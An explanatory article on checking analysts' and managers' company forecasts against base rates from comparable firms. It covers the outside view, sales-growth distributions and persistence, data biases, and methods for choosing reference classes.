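# Testing analyst and management forecasts of company results against the record of comparable firms

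## What are analyst and management forecasts, and what is a reference class?

Analyst and management forecasts are predictions of a company's future results, such as its sales, earnings or growth rate, made by financial analysts and by the company's own managers. Investors rely on both because the value of a share depends on what the company will earn. One way to check a forecast is to see how similar firms have fared. If an analyst expects sales to grow 20% a year for five years, we can collect past cases of firms that looked similar at the start and count how many grew at least that fast. These cases are the reference class, and the proportion that grew at least that fast is the base rate for that outcome.

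### Who makes the forecasts, and of what

Most published forecasts come from sell-side analysts, who work at brokerages and investment banks and write research for the firm's clients. Each usually follows a modest number of companies in one industry, keeps a spreadsheet model of their accounts and revises it as news arrives. Buy-side analysts do similar work for the funds that own the shares, so their incentives differ. Their forecasts normally stay inside the fund, where outsiders can rarely check them, so most research on accuracy concerns the sell side.

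Managers also publish forecasts, called management guidance, usually in a press release or on a call with investors. Refinitiv's *I/B/E/S Guidance User Guide* (2021), the manual for a commercial database of guidance, defines it broadly as any forward-looking statement by a company that gives insight into its future financial performance. Guidance may be a single figure or a range. Refinitiv's staff convert it so that they can compare it with analysts' forecasts. For example, if last year's figure was 100 million and the company expects 15% growth, they enter 115 million, and a flag shows whether that is above, below or in line with the analysts' average.

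The best-known quantity that analysts forecast is earnings per share (EPS). The equipment maker Graco, in a glossary for investors, defines it as net income from continuing operations divided by the average number of shares over the year. Analysts also forecast sales and operating profit, which is what remains of sales after the costs of running the business. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of sales. Sales are the easiest of these to compare across companies because percentage growth in sales is nearly always meaningful, while percentage growth in earnings is not when a company goes from a loss to a profit.

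Long-term growth forecasts are vaguer. They give an analyst's estimate of yearly earnings growth over roughly the next three to five years, but *EPS Long Term Growth*, a definition page from the data provider YCharts, warns that the time frame varies between analysts and that the figure often cannot be reconciled with the same company's yearly EPS forecasts. Graco's glossary instead defines the period as the company's next full business cycle. A tester therefore has to decide what to compare the forecast with. One choice is the five-year compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would turn the starting figure into the final one.

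These kinds of forecast differ greatly in horizon, the time between making a forecast and the period it covers. A company may give guidance for the current quarter when the quarter is half over. A long-term growth forecast covers years in which the company may have different products or managers, or may no longer be independent.

### How analysts' forecasts become a consensus

The consensus forecast is the mean or the median of analysts' current forecasts for a company. A forecast far from the rest pulls the mean toward it but hardly moves the median.

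Much of the academic work uses I/B/E/S, the Institutional Brokers' Estimate System, which now belongs to the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). According to LSEG's product page, *Broker Estimates*, it covers more than 22,000 companies and includes forecasts from over 18,000 analysts at about 950 firms. According to VU Amsterdam's library guide, *Finding data*, the data come as a monthly snapshot of the consensus, which starts in January 1976 for American companies, and a timeline of individual analysts' forecasts, which starts in 1983.

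In the 1998 I/B/E/S guide to that timeline, each record has codes for the company, broker and analyst, along with the measure, the fiscal period, the forecast value, the date the forecast entered the database and the date it was last confirmed. A researcher can use these fields to reconstruct the consensus on a past day, though only roughly, at least for the early years. Until June 1993 the source files didn't mark the day an analyst stopped forecasting a company, so I/B/E/S estimated those dates with an algorithm.

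Data providers also edit the consensus by excluding some forecasts. When a forecast departs from the standard that most analysts of the company use, I/B/E/S staff try to contact the analyst, and they can keep the forecast on file but leave it out of the average. After a profit warning, once some analysts have begun to revise, Refinitiv drops unrevised forecasts unless they already reflected the event, as Stockopedia's *About our estimates data* explains. It also excludes forecasts made on a different accounting basis from the majority's, for example when analysts disagree about whether restructuring costs are exceptional.

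I/B/E/S records a company's reported earnings on the same basis as the forecasts, which it says is mostly operating earnings rather than net income. Comparing an I/B/E/S forecast with the net income in the annual report therefore adds errors that come only from the difference in accounting basis. Net income includes one-off items, which are more often charges than gains, so these errors tend to make analysts look too optimistic.

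### The inside view and the outside view

An analyst normally begins with details of the company itself, such as its order book, its new factory or what the finance director said last week. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo called a forecast built from the details of the case the inside view, and one built from the results of similar cases the outside view.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a project that Kahneman joined in 1976 to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After the team had made good progress for about a year, Kahneman asked everyone at a meeting to write down how many months they would need to have a complete draft ready for the Ministry of Education. The answers, including his own, ranged from 18 to 30 months.

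Kahneman then asked the team's expert in curriculum development how long other teams that had tried to build a curriculum from nothing had taken from a comparable stage. The web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the reply. About 40% of the teams had eventually given up. Of the others, the expert could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. If anything, the resources and potential of Kahneman's team were slightly below average.

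The team dropped the subject and carried on. It finished about eight years later, by which time the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody ever used the textbook. Kahneman adds in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the expert's own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, which matters for company forecasts. The expert knew the other teams' record but had not thought to use it until somebody asked.

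The expert supplied a base rate. Kahneman calls the forecast based on it a baseline prediction, which is the one you would make if you knew nothing about a case except its category. You can then adjust it for what you know about the case, here slightly for the worse. The 40% who gave up belong in the count, because if the expert had recalled only finished textbooks, the team would have heard "seven to ten years" and nothing about the chance of never finishing. A growth record that omits bankrupt firms has the same defect, which statisticians call survivorship bias.

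The details of a case can mislead partly because a plan works out only if nothing serious goes wrong, and the chance that something will can be high even when each possible problem is unlikely. With ten independent hazards of 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 40%. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time finds each one remote and adds a few months for safety. A forecast that a company will double its sales in five years is open to the same mistake, since it may need the new product to ship on time, the competitor to hold its prices and the economy to stay out of recession. Taking the outside view doesn't require listing the hazards, because the results of the other cases already reflect them.

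Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that, given equal intelligence and skill, the outside view "is much more likely to yield a ..." (quoted in the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*). The curriculum story illustrates this claim but is weak evidence for it, because it is one case and the reference class was whatever one person could remember in a meeting. Kahneman concedes this and calls the outside view's accuracy on that occasion a fluke.

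### Where the idea came from

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency that appeared in print in 1979, distinguished singular information, such as what a publisher knows about a new novel's author, style and plot, from distributional information, such as what the publisher knows about how novels sell. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable. They called forecasting from singular information the "internal" approach and forecasting from distributional information the "external" approach. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo dates the present terms, "inside view" and "outside view", to about 1993 and to work with Kahneman. Kahneman's own account shares the credit with Amos Tversky.

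Two points from the 1977 report apply directly to companies. First, development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but quite easy to compare by percentage cost overrun. Similarly, a software firm and a grocer are hard to compare by dollar sales, but growth rates put them on one scale. Second, Kahneman and Tversky thought the expert's judgment held much useful information, and they proposed a five-step correction that moves the expert's estimate toward the average of the reference class instead of discarding it. They also warned that nobody had yet systematically evaluated the procedure.

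Lovallo and Kahneman presented the method to executives in a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Collins quotes their example in *The outside view*, in which a studio wants to forecast ticket sales for a new film. The studio gathers recent films of the same genre with similar actors and budgets. It may find that they sold $40 million of tickets on average but that sales varied widely, with 10% of the films selling less than $2 million and 5% selling more than $120 million.

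Practical use of reference classes began in transport planning, and Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the first instance. In finance, McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”* reports on a private-equity group that estimated the return on one of its investments step by step and arrived at a median of about 50%. The group then filled in a table of comparable investments and saw that its estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The comparison could not show which figure was right, because the investment was still running.

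Researchers were late to apply reference classes to company sales. In *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (2021), Theising, Wied and Ziggel found only one earlier method for building reference classes to forecast cash flows and the figures behind them, and its creators had not tested it on past data.

### How to measure a forecast's error

The figures below are invented. They show forecast and actual sales growth over one year for five firms. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

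| Firm | Forecast | Outcome | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 5% | +7 |
| B | 8% | 9% | −1 |
| C | 9% | 4% | +5 |
| D | 6% | 5% | +1 |
| E | 15% | 12% | +3 |
| Average | 10% | 7% | +3 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared errors: (49 + 1 + 25 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 17. Squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones, and firm A alone supplies more than half of the total. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error, 3² = 9, plus the variance of the errors, 8.

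Bias is the part of the error that someone could have predicted from information available at the time. If forecasts had also run 3 points too high in earlier years, the +3 would be bias, and a reader could have subtracted it in advance. One year of results from five firms cannot establish that, because an unforeseen recession would push all the errors up together without any forecaster being biased. Bias can also differ between firms. If high forecasts overshoot by more than low ones, the size of a forecast helps predict its error.

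Noise is random scatter in forecasts that carries no information about the outcome. Suppose the 12% for firm A is the mean of forecasts by two analysts, who read the same accounts and arrived at 9% and 15%. Their errors are +4 and +10 points, and the average of the squared errors is 58. The squared error of their mean forecast is 49. Averaging removes the 9 that came from their scatter, but leaves their shared error of 7 points. A consensus forecast is useful because it reduces noise, but it can't correct an error that the analysts share. The spread of 8 in the table also combines noise with the effects of events that no analyst could have foreseen.

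A percentile gives a figure's place in the reference class. Theising and colleagues compute it by counting the cases at or below the figure and dividing by the number of cases:

P(Y ≤ y) ≈ (number of cases with growth of y or less) / (number of cases)

If firm A's reference class holds 200 past cases, and 170 of them grew by 12% or less, its forecast of 12% growth is at the 85th percentile.

### What a comparison with similar firms can answer

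The percentile shows whether a forecast is unusual. To meet a forecast at the 85th percentile, firm A would have to grow faster than most firms like it have, so the analyst ought to have a reason for expecting that. The reason may be a good one, since 30 of those firms did grow faster than the forecast. Firm A's result alone will seldom show whether the forecast was reasonable.

Researchers can test whether forecasts as a group are skewed by comparing hundreds or thousands of them with actual results. For example, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, compared I/B/E/S long-term growth forecasts with the growth that followed and judged the forecasts overly optimistic.

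Whether the expert's forecasts are more accurate than the base rate is a separate question. Suppose that firms like the five in the table had grown by 6% on average in the past. Forecasting 6% for each of the five would give a mean squared error of 10.2, well below the analysts' 17. But subtracting 3 points from each of the analysts' forecasts, based on their errors in earlier years, would reduce their mean squared error to 8, below the base rate's 10.2. The analysts could tell to some extent which firms would grow faster, but their original forecasts were less accurate than the base rate because they were too high.

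## How fast do companies grow, and does fast growth last?

The typical American public company increases its sales by about 4% a year after inflation, and few grow much faster for long. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) covers the growth of 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019, excluding financial and property companies. The data come from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. Each firm is counted once for every starting year, so a long-lived company appears many times.

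| Yearly sales growth over | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.9% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Mean | 10.6% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 32.3 | 19.1 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of cases at zero or below | 36.6% | 34.5% | 32.5% | 28.9% |
| Share above 20% | 24.3% | 18.4% | 14.5% | 8.5% |
| Share above 45% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% |

Theising calculated the mean and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, after dropping the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of cases.

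Sales grew by more than 20% a year for five years in about one case in seven. In 4.4% of cases they grew by more than 45% a year, which multiplies sales more than sixfold over five years. Only 1.5% kept up that pace for ten years, which multiplies sales about fortyfold. Nearly a third of the firms had no higher sales after five years than at the start.

Mean growth is above median growth at every horizon because sales can't fall by more than 100% but can rise without limit. If sales double and then halve, they end where they began, yet the average of +100% and −50% is +25%. Tiny firms can distort the mean most, since a start-up whose sales go from $10,000 to $10 million has grown by 99,900%. Without the trimming, mean one-year growth in these data is 115.7%. The median is therefore a better guide to what usually happens.

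The distribution narrows over longer horizons mainly because good and bad years offset each other. If each year's growth were independent of the last, the spread of average annual growth would shrink with the square root of the number of years. The one-year spread of 32.3 points would then fall to about 14.4 at five years, almost exactly the figure in the table. The close match is partly a coincidence, because two other effects work in opposite directions. Sales growth persists a little, which slows the narrowing, and firms that collapse drop out of the longer columns, which speeds it up.

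### Big companies grow more slowly

Larger companies also tend to grow more slowly, and their growth rates vary less. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016), published by the bank Credit Suisse, covers the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value from 1950 to 2015. Among those that started with sales below $325 million, the median company grew 11.2% a year over five years after inflation, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points. Among those that started above $50 billion, the median was 1.5% and the standard deviation 8.3 points. In the small group, 7.2% of cases exceeded 45% a year over five years. None of the 1,810 cases in the large group did, and only about 1% exceeded 20%.

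Very large companies tend to be less likely to grow fast, partly because a company with sales of $50 billion has to add $10 billion to grow by 20%. Large companies also usually sell many products in many places, so good years in some partly offset bad years in others.

The 11.2% figure for small companies is a poor guide to such companies in general, because a firm with modest sales gets into the world's top 1,000 by market value only if investors already expect a great deal from it.

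### Does fast growth last?

Share prices often depend on how fast companies can grow and for how long. Chan and colleagues considered a share priced at 100 times the company's forecast earnings. If that ratio falls to a more ordinary 20 over ten years and investors accept a return of 10% a year, earnings must grow by 29.2% a year for the decade. Only about one in twenty surviving companies has managed that. The price makes sense only if investors can identify such companies in advance, and the obvious way to try is to look for companies that have already been growing fast.

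A single exceptional year can produce a high average over several years, so Chan and colleagues ignored the size of each year's growth and counted runs of above-median years. At the end of every year from 1951 to 1997, they took the US-listed companies in Compustat, about 2,900 on average, and compared each company's growth in every following year with the median for that year. A company that beat the median five years in a row had a five-year run. If one year's growth did not help predict the next, a company would have a 50% chance of beating the median each year and a 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, chance of doing so five years in a row.

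| Share of surviving firms above the median every year for | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Operating income before depreciation | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Earnings (income before extraordinary items) | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected by chance | 3.1% | 0.1% |

Of the 1,878 firms that survived five years, 118 had above-median sales growth every year, while about 59 would have done so by chance. Sales growth therefore showed clear persistence, although about 94% of the firms fell below the median at least once. For earnings growth, 57 firms were above the median every year, close to the 59 expected by chance.

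Among companies that had beaten the median in sales growth for three years in a row and survived three more, 22.8% also beat it in all three of those later years, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance. For earnings growth, the proportion was 12.5%, the same as chance.

Chan and colleagues suggest several reasons why sales growth lasts. Customers' tastes shift slowly, and a company can keep opening stores, entering new markets or launching products for years. It can also increase sales by cutting prices or offering easier credit, and some managers pursue market share whether or not it is profitable. But costs tend to rise at the same time, and competitors enter profitable markets. Profit is a small share of sales, so a small change in the margin can outweigh the growth in sales. If a company with a 10% margin raises its sales by 10% while its margin slips to 9%, its profit falls by 1%.

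One objection to the earnings result is that the runs test is too strict for such an erratic measure. Say a company earns $100 million, then $60 million because of a lawsuit, then $110 million. Its earnings growth is −40% followed by +83%, though the underlying business may have grown by a steady 5% a year. To allow for this, the researchers also counted firms that beat the median in any five years out of six. For earnings, 9.9% of firms did so, against 9.4% expected by chance. For sales, 15.6% did. Occasional bad years therefore don't explain the lack of persistence in earnings growth, though this looser test could still miss a steady trend in earnings that swing every year.

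Technology and drug companies were another possible exception. Their sales growth persisted more than average, with 8.5% beating the median of all companies five years in a row. For earnings growth, 4.1% did so, or 14 firms compared with the 10 expected by chance. Even this small excess probably overstates their persistence, because the median included slow-growing companies such as utilities. Other clues that investors use, such as a high share price relative to earnings, also did little to identify which companies' earnings would grow fastest.

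### How quickly results return to the average

The runs test shows whether growth persists, and the correlation between growth in one period and growth in the next shows how strongly. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the 1,000 largest companies, Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.30 between sales growth in one year and the next. The correlation was 0.17 between successive three-year periods and 0.19 between successive five-year periods.

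Low correlations like these mean that most of an unusual growth rate disappears in the following period, a pattern known as regression toward the mean. Take companies whose sales have grown 25% a year for three years, when the median for the whole group is 5.4%. Their expected growth over the next three years is roughly

5.4% + 0.17 × (25% − 5.4%) = 8.7%

That figure is an average for many such companies. Some will carry on at 25% and others will shrink.

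Profitability fades much more slowly than growth. Mauboussin and colleagues measured gross profitability, which is sales minus the cost of the goods sold, divided by assets. Its correlation was 0.95 from one year to the next and 0.82 over five years. This is consistent with the finding that earnings growth doesn't last. A company that makes 30 cents of gross profit on every dollar of assets, year after year, has perfectly persistent profitability, but its gross profit doesn't grow unless it adds assets.

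The pace of the fade also differs by industry. For cash flow return on investment, an inflation-adjusted measure of what a company earns on its operating assets, the correlation between values four years apart was 0.78 for makers of consumer staples and 0.35 for energy companies, whose returns move with commodity prices. It is better to measure the correlation over the full forecast period than to compound a one-year figure. In consumer staples, the one-year correlation is 0.89, which compounds to only 0.63 over four years. Compounding makes the fade look faster than it is because part of any single year's change is temporary.

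Economists usually attribute the fade to competition, as Chan and colleagues do. Mauboussin and colleagues point out that competition can't be the whole explanation. They grouped about 6,600 companies by their 2005 returns and found that the extremes had moved toward the middle by 2015. They found the same pattern when they grouped the companies by their 2015 returns and looked back to 2005, which competition can't explain because it doesn't work backward in time. Whenever the correlation between two periods is below 1, the companies at the extremes in one period will on average be nearer the middle in the other, whatever the cause.

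Companies also do not become more alike. The spread of returns in 2015 was almost the same as in 2005, because other companies had replaced those at the top and bottom.

### Has the distribution shifted?

A base rate is only useful if the past still resembles the present, and Amazon is the usual example of one that failed. In 2017 *The Economist* quoted an analyst who expected Amazon's sales, which were $136 billion in 2016, to grow 16% a year through 2025. According to the 2016 base rates, no company with sales above $100 billion had ever grown that fast for that long. Amazon's sales grew just under 25% a year to $514 billion in 2022, almost the level the analyst had forecast for 2025.

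In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) question their own earlier work because companies now invest more in intangible assets, such as software, drug formulas and brands, than in factories and machines. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so a successful company can grow very quickly. A better product can also suddenly make the software worthless, leaving the company with little to sell off. Very fast growth and steep decline should therefore both become more common.

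One study measured sales growth from 1984 to 2020 at companies in the Russell 3000, an index that covers nearly all of the US stock market by value. Over five years, before adjusting for inflation, median growth was 10.4% a year in health care, the industry that relies most on intangibles. It was 7.9% in technology, 6.0% in consumer companies and 5.0% in manufacturing. The standard deviation of growth rates was 30.6 percentage points in health care and 13.1 in manufacturing.

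The difference in median growth between industries mostly remains among companies of similar size, but the difference in spread is less consistent. Among companies with sales of $1 billion to $5 billion, the five-year standard deviation was 9.8 points in health care and 10.7 in manufacturing, so health care's very wide overall spread comes from its small firms. Technology was still more variable than manufacturing in that size range, at 14.1 points. Comparing industries also gives only indirect evidence of change over time.

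There is some direct evidence that the gap between the fastest- and slowest-growing companies widened before the rise of the internet giants. In the sample that Chan and colleagues used, the fastest 2% of companies over an average ten-year period increased their sales by more than 27.6% a year. In the ten years to 1998, the threshold was 32.9%. The slowest 2% shrank by at least 9.6% a year over an average period and by at least 16.1% a year in the ten years to 1998. Some of this widening probably comes from the growth of the database, which covered 359 eligible firms at the start of the study and about 6,825 at the end, many of them small.

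The most recent figures, which run to 2024, come from *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026). They cover nearly 18,900 five-year periods for US companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion. Mean sales growth was 7.0% a year before adjusting for inflation, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. Mauboussin and Callahan used this record to judge a projection by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that its sales would rise from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. No company in the record had grown that fast. The projection is about 9.5 standard deviations above the mean, but a bell curve would understate its chances because real growth rates have fatter tails. About one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year, where a bell curve predicts practically none. Mauboussin and Callahan also count ChatGPT's unusually fast adoption in the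 projection's favour. Because the data pool 75 years, they can't show whether extreme growth has become more or less common. Amazon's growth shows that the lack of a precedent justifies a low probability, but not a probability of zero.

### What distorts the record

A company needs sales at both ends of a period to have a growth rate, so growth figures exclude firms that vanished. In Theising's data, 97% of firms survived one year, 90% three years, 76% five years and 48% ten. The share of firms that grew by more than 20% a year over five years falls from 14.5% to about 11% if we count the vanished firms as falling short. The share over ten years falls from 8.5% to about 4%.

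That correction is too harsh, because most companies that leave the stock market do so through a merger or takeover, and a fast-growing firm may be bought because it is growing. Still, the firms that leave tend to be weaker. Chan and colleagues found median earnings growth of 10.6% a year among companies that lasted ten years and 8.2% among those that lasted at least five but not ten.

The persistence in sales growth doesn't seem to come from survivorship, which could bias the test because it compares survivors with a median that includes firms about to disappear. Five-year runs in sales growth occurred in 6.6% of the companies that lasted the decade and in 4.5% of those that didn't, both above the 3.1% expected by chance.

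When Compustat added a company, it often added that company's earlier accounts too. The companies it added had usually done well, so growth in the 1950s looks faster than it was.

In an average year, 29% of the companies that Chan and colleagues studied had negative earnings and so no meaningful growth rate. They could calculate five-year earnings growth for only 1,398 of the 1,884 firms that survived the period. The missing quarter were largely companies in trouble and young companies that had yet to make a profit, so they were not typical firms. Growth rates can also be enormous when starting profits are tiny. A recovery from one cent a share to a dollar counts as growth of 9,900%. To be among the fastest-growing 2% over five years, a firm had to grow by 62.4% a year in earnings or 40.5% a year in sales. The runs test needed a figure for every year, so the researchers ranked firms by change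 in income relative to share price and gave each loss-making firm the average growth rate of the two firms nearest to it.

If two companies with sales of $10 billion each combine, the buyer's sales double and the other company disappears from the data, even though the two businesses together sell no more than before. Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), a follow-up to the OpenAI comparison, reports that most of the fastest growers got there through mergers and acquisitions. A forecast that assumes no takeovers therefore has even fewer precedents than the tables suggest. Measuring sales per share, as Chan and colleagues do, removes much of the effect when the buyer pays with new shares, but not when it pays with cash or debt.

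**Inflation.** Studies that seem to disagree about typical growth are often measuring different things.

| Study | Companies | Inflation | Median five-year sales growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theising | US, 1950–2019 | Removed | 4.1% |
| Mauboussin and colleagues | 1,000 largest worldwide, 1950–2015 | Removed | 5.2% |
| Mauboussin and Callahan | Russell 3000, 1984–2020 | Included | 6.5% |
| Chan and colleagues | US-listed, 1951–1998, per share | Included | 10.2% |

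The last figure is high partly because Chan and colleagues assume that shareholders reinvest their dividends. Their median growth rate for earnings over ten years is also about 10% a year. Subtracting 2.5 points for dividends and 4 for inflation leaves about 3.5%, close to the American economy's growth of 3.4% a year.

Analysts' forecasts normally include inflation, so a tester has to adjust for it before comparing them with real growth rates. With inflation at 3%, a forecast of 20% a year is about 16.5% in real terms. Roughly 18% of Theising's five-year cases grew faster than that. Looking up 20% in the first table without adjusting for inflation would give 14.5%.

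## How do you choose the companies to compare with?

One company belongs to many possible reference classes, and each class can give a different base rate. For example, an American company with sales of $300 million that ranks among the world's 1,000 most valuable fits at least three classes, which give different odds that its sales will grow by more than 45% a year for five years. Of all the large companies that Mauboussin and colleagues studied, 1.3% grew that fast. Of those that started with sales below $325 million, 7.2% did. Among American companies of every size, the figure in Theising's data is 4.4%. The choice of class alone can therefore change the estimate more than fivefold.

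Philosophers call this the reference class problem. According to the encyclopedia article *Reference class problem*, the English logician John Venn set it out in 1876. Venn observed that everything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. His example was whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. The death records of fifty-year-old Englishmen give one probability, and the records of consumptives give a lower one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed the problem under its present name in a 1949 book, and the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reprints the passage.

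According to the website Bayesian Statistics, Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But you can always narrow a class further, by Smith's town, trade or diet, until it contains only Smith. The frequency of reaching sixty-one in that class is either 0 or 1, and you can't know which in advance. So to follow the advice, you first have to decide how many cases make the statistics reliable.

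Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem of choosing a comparison group also affects people who define probability as something other than a frequency, such as a person's degree of belief, though it is often thought to affect only the frequency definition. An analyst who calls a 20% chance "just my opinion" still has to decide which features of the company to base that opinion on.

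### A large class or a similar one?

A small class gives an unreliable base rate because of chance. Suppose 15% of firms like ours grow by more than 20% a year. A class of 20 will contain three fast growers on average, but it could easily contain one or five, giving an estimated base rate of 5% or 25%. The standard error is 8 percentage points. With 1,000 firms it falls to about 1 point. In practice the error is larger, because the same company usually appears in the class several times, and two five-year periods that start a year apart share four years.

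A large class has the opposite problem because it includes firms that behave differently. Ideally, however you divided the class, each subgroup would have the same base rate as the whole. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, a 2025 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, nobody can confirm this with finite data because it would mean checking every possible division.

In Morgan Stanley's follow-up on OpenAI, Mauboussin and Callahan started with every American company that had sales of $2 billion to $5 billion, then narrowed the group step by step to companies closer to OpenAI's business. The growth rates they used cover five years and include inflation.

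| Class | Cases | Mean growth per year | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies of that size | 19,264 | 6.9% | 11.1 |
| Information technology | 1,610 | 6.1% | 13.3 |
| Software and services | 580 | 5.1% | 14.7 |
| Software only | 350 | 5.4% | 14.7 |

Narrowing the comparison to information technology removed more than nine-tenths of the cases. It showed that technology companies vary more but have not grown faster on average. Narrowing further, from software and services to software alone, added almost no information. The mean moved by 0.3 points, while the sampling error of a mean from 350 cases is at least 0.8 points.

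Readers had asked for the narrower classes, hoping that OpenAI's projection would look more plausible when compared with other software companies. Mauboussin and Callahan replied, correctly, that the fastest-growing company in part of a sample can't grow faster than the fastest in the whole sample. They also attributed the request to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. That criticism is too harsh, because the share of software companies that grow fast can exceed the share of all companies that do, even though fast-growing software companies can't outnumber all fast-growing companies. Small companies, at 7.2%, are an example of a narrower class with a higher share.

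Including earlier decades also adds cases, but those cases may be less similar to the company being forecast. For companies of the size in the table, mean growth after inflation was 7.5% a year over periods that began in the 1960s, 2.1% in the 1980s and 2.4% in the 2010s. The standard deviation was 5.4 points in the 1950s and 12.6 in the 1990s. Someone forecasting today has to decide whether to include the 1960s in the comparison.

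One compromise is to keep a large class but give the most similar cases more weight. Mauboussin and colleagues credit this idea to the decision researchers Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer. Theising tested simpler methods, which either include a past case or leave it out.

### Industry codes and size classes

All four methods described here start with a set of candidates, which are past cases from a fixed number of years, called the window. To prevent look-ahead bias, the outcome of each case must have been known by the date of the forecast. For a five-year forecast made at the end of 2010, the most recent usable case started in 2005.

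The most familiar method is to compare a company with others in its industry. The Standard Industrial Classification, an American system of numerical codes, uses the first two digits for a broad group and the first three for a narrower one. Code 28 is chemicals, for example, and 283 is drugs. A drug maker's reference class is every candidate with the same digits, so the two-digit class also includes makers of paint, soap and fertilizer. Theising's data contain 63 two-digit groups and 250 three-digit groups. Over the full seventy years, the median two-digit group has 2,646 cases and the median three-digit group has 622.

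Mauboussin and Callahan proposed in 2015 to group companies by sales instead. In Theising's version, you sort the candidates by inflation-adjusted sales, divide them into ten equal groups, and make an eleventh from the largest 1%. The company's reference class is the group it falls into.

In February 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, hoped to increase sales by 50% a year for ten years from a base of about $6 billion. Mauboussin and colleagues looked up companies that had started with sales of $4.5 billion to $7 billion. Only 0.2% had grown by 30% to 35% a year for ten years, and none had grown faster.

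Fixed classes give misleading base rates near their borders. In the same tables, only 1.3% of companies with sales of $325 million to $700 million grew by more than 45% a year over five years. A company with sales of $326 million therefore gets a base rate of 1.3%, while one with $324 million gets the 7.2% of the class below. An extra $2 million of sales can't make that much difference. The true chance of such fast growth presumably declines gradually as companies get bigger.

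The border between size classes also separates companies from some of their best comparisons. A company at $324 million is grouped with firms a tenth of its size but not with one at $326 million. Computer programs that sort firms into clusters have the same problem, because a firm at the edge of one cluster may be closer to members of the next cluster than to most of its own.

### Nearest neighbours on one variable

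Theising and colleagues avoid borders between classes by building a separate class around each company, with that company in the middle. You choose one variable, such as operating margin, and rank the company and all the candidates by it. You then take a fixed percentage of the candidates, those ranked closest to the company. With 1,000 candidates and a percentage of 5%, a company ranked 400th gets the candidates ranked from about 375th to 425th.

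Companies near the ends of the ranking are exceptions. A company ranked 990th out of 1,000 doesn't have 25 candidates above it, so its class is the top 50. Most of those firms are less extreme than the company itself, so the method is weakest for the unusual companies whose forecasts most need checking.

The method uses ranks because company figures are very lopsided. The median operating margin in the data is 6%, but the mean is −403%, since a firm with hardly any sales can lose many times what it sells. If the method used raw figures, a few such firms would dominate any measure of distance. The researchers tried 27 variables, including size, margins, share-price ratios, past sales growth and past changes in margin. They varied the share of candidates from 1% to 5% and the window from 5 to 30 years, and required at least 20 cases in every class.

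### Several variables at once

Theising extended the method to several variables and tried three ways of combining the rankings. Suppose we want a class of about 100 companies from 1,000 candidates, and our company ranks 400th by margin and 700th by sales. Candidate A ranks 410th by margin and 300th by sales, so it matches closely on margin but poorly on sales. Candidate B ranks 470th by margin and 760th by sales, a fair match on both.

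- Adding the gaps in rank gives 10 + 400 = 410 for A and 70 + 60 = 130 for B. The class consists of the 100 candidates with the smallest totals, which would normally include B and exclude A.
- Intersection makes a list of nearest neighbours for each variable and keeps only candidates that are on every list. Few are, so the lists have to be longer. With 200 names on each, they reach about 100 ranks either way, and B gets in while A does not.
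- Union keeps candidates that are on any of the lists, so the lists can be shorter. With 50 names on each, they reach about 25 ranks either way. A gets in because of its margin, and B doesn't.

Adding more variables soon causes problems, partly because many of them measure nearly the same thing. Sales, total assets and shareholders' equity all measure size, so a method that uses all three counts size three times. Theising found that combining all the current figures with past growth and past margins gave a worse result than the best single variable, and at one year worse than using the whole market.

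Principal component analysis removes the overlap between variables by replacing them with uncorrelated weighted sums of the originals, called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between firms as a single figure can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Sales, assets and equity would largely merge into one component for size. Keeping only two or three components discards little information when the variables overlap heavily.

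The version that did best for one-year forecasts works like this:

1. Collect all candidates from the past 30 years that have nine figures available. These are sales, total assets, equity, operating margin, the share price relative to earnings and to equity, beta (how strongly the share moves with the market), the past year's sales growth and the past year's change in margin.
2. Replace each figure with its rank.
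3. Calculate the principal components and keep the first three.
4. For each component, take the third of 1% of candidates closest to the company.
5. Combine the three lists by union.

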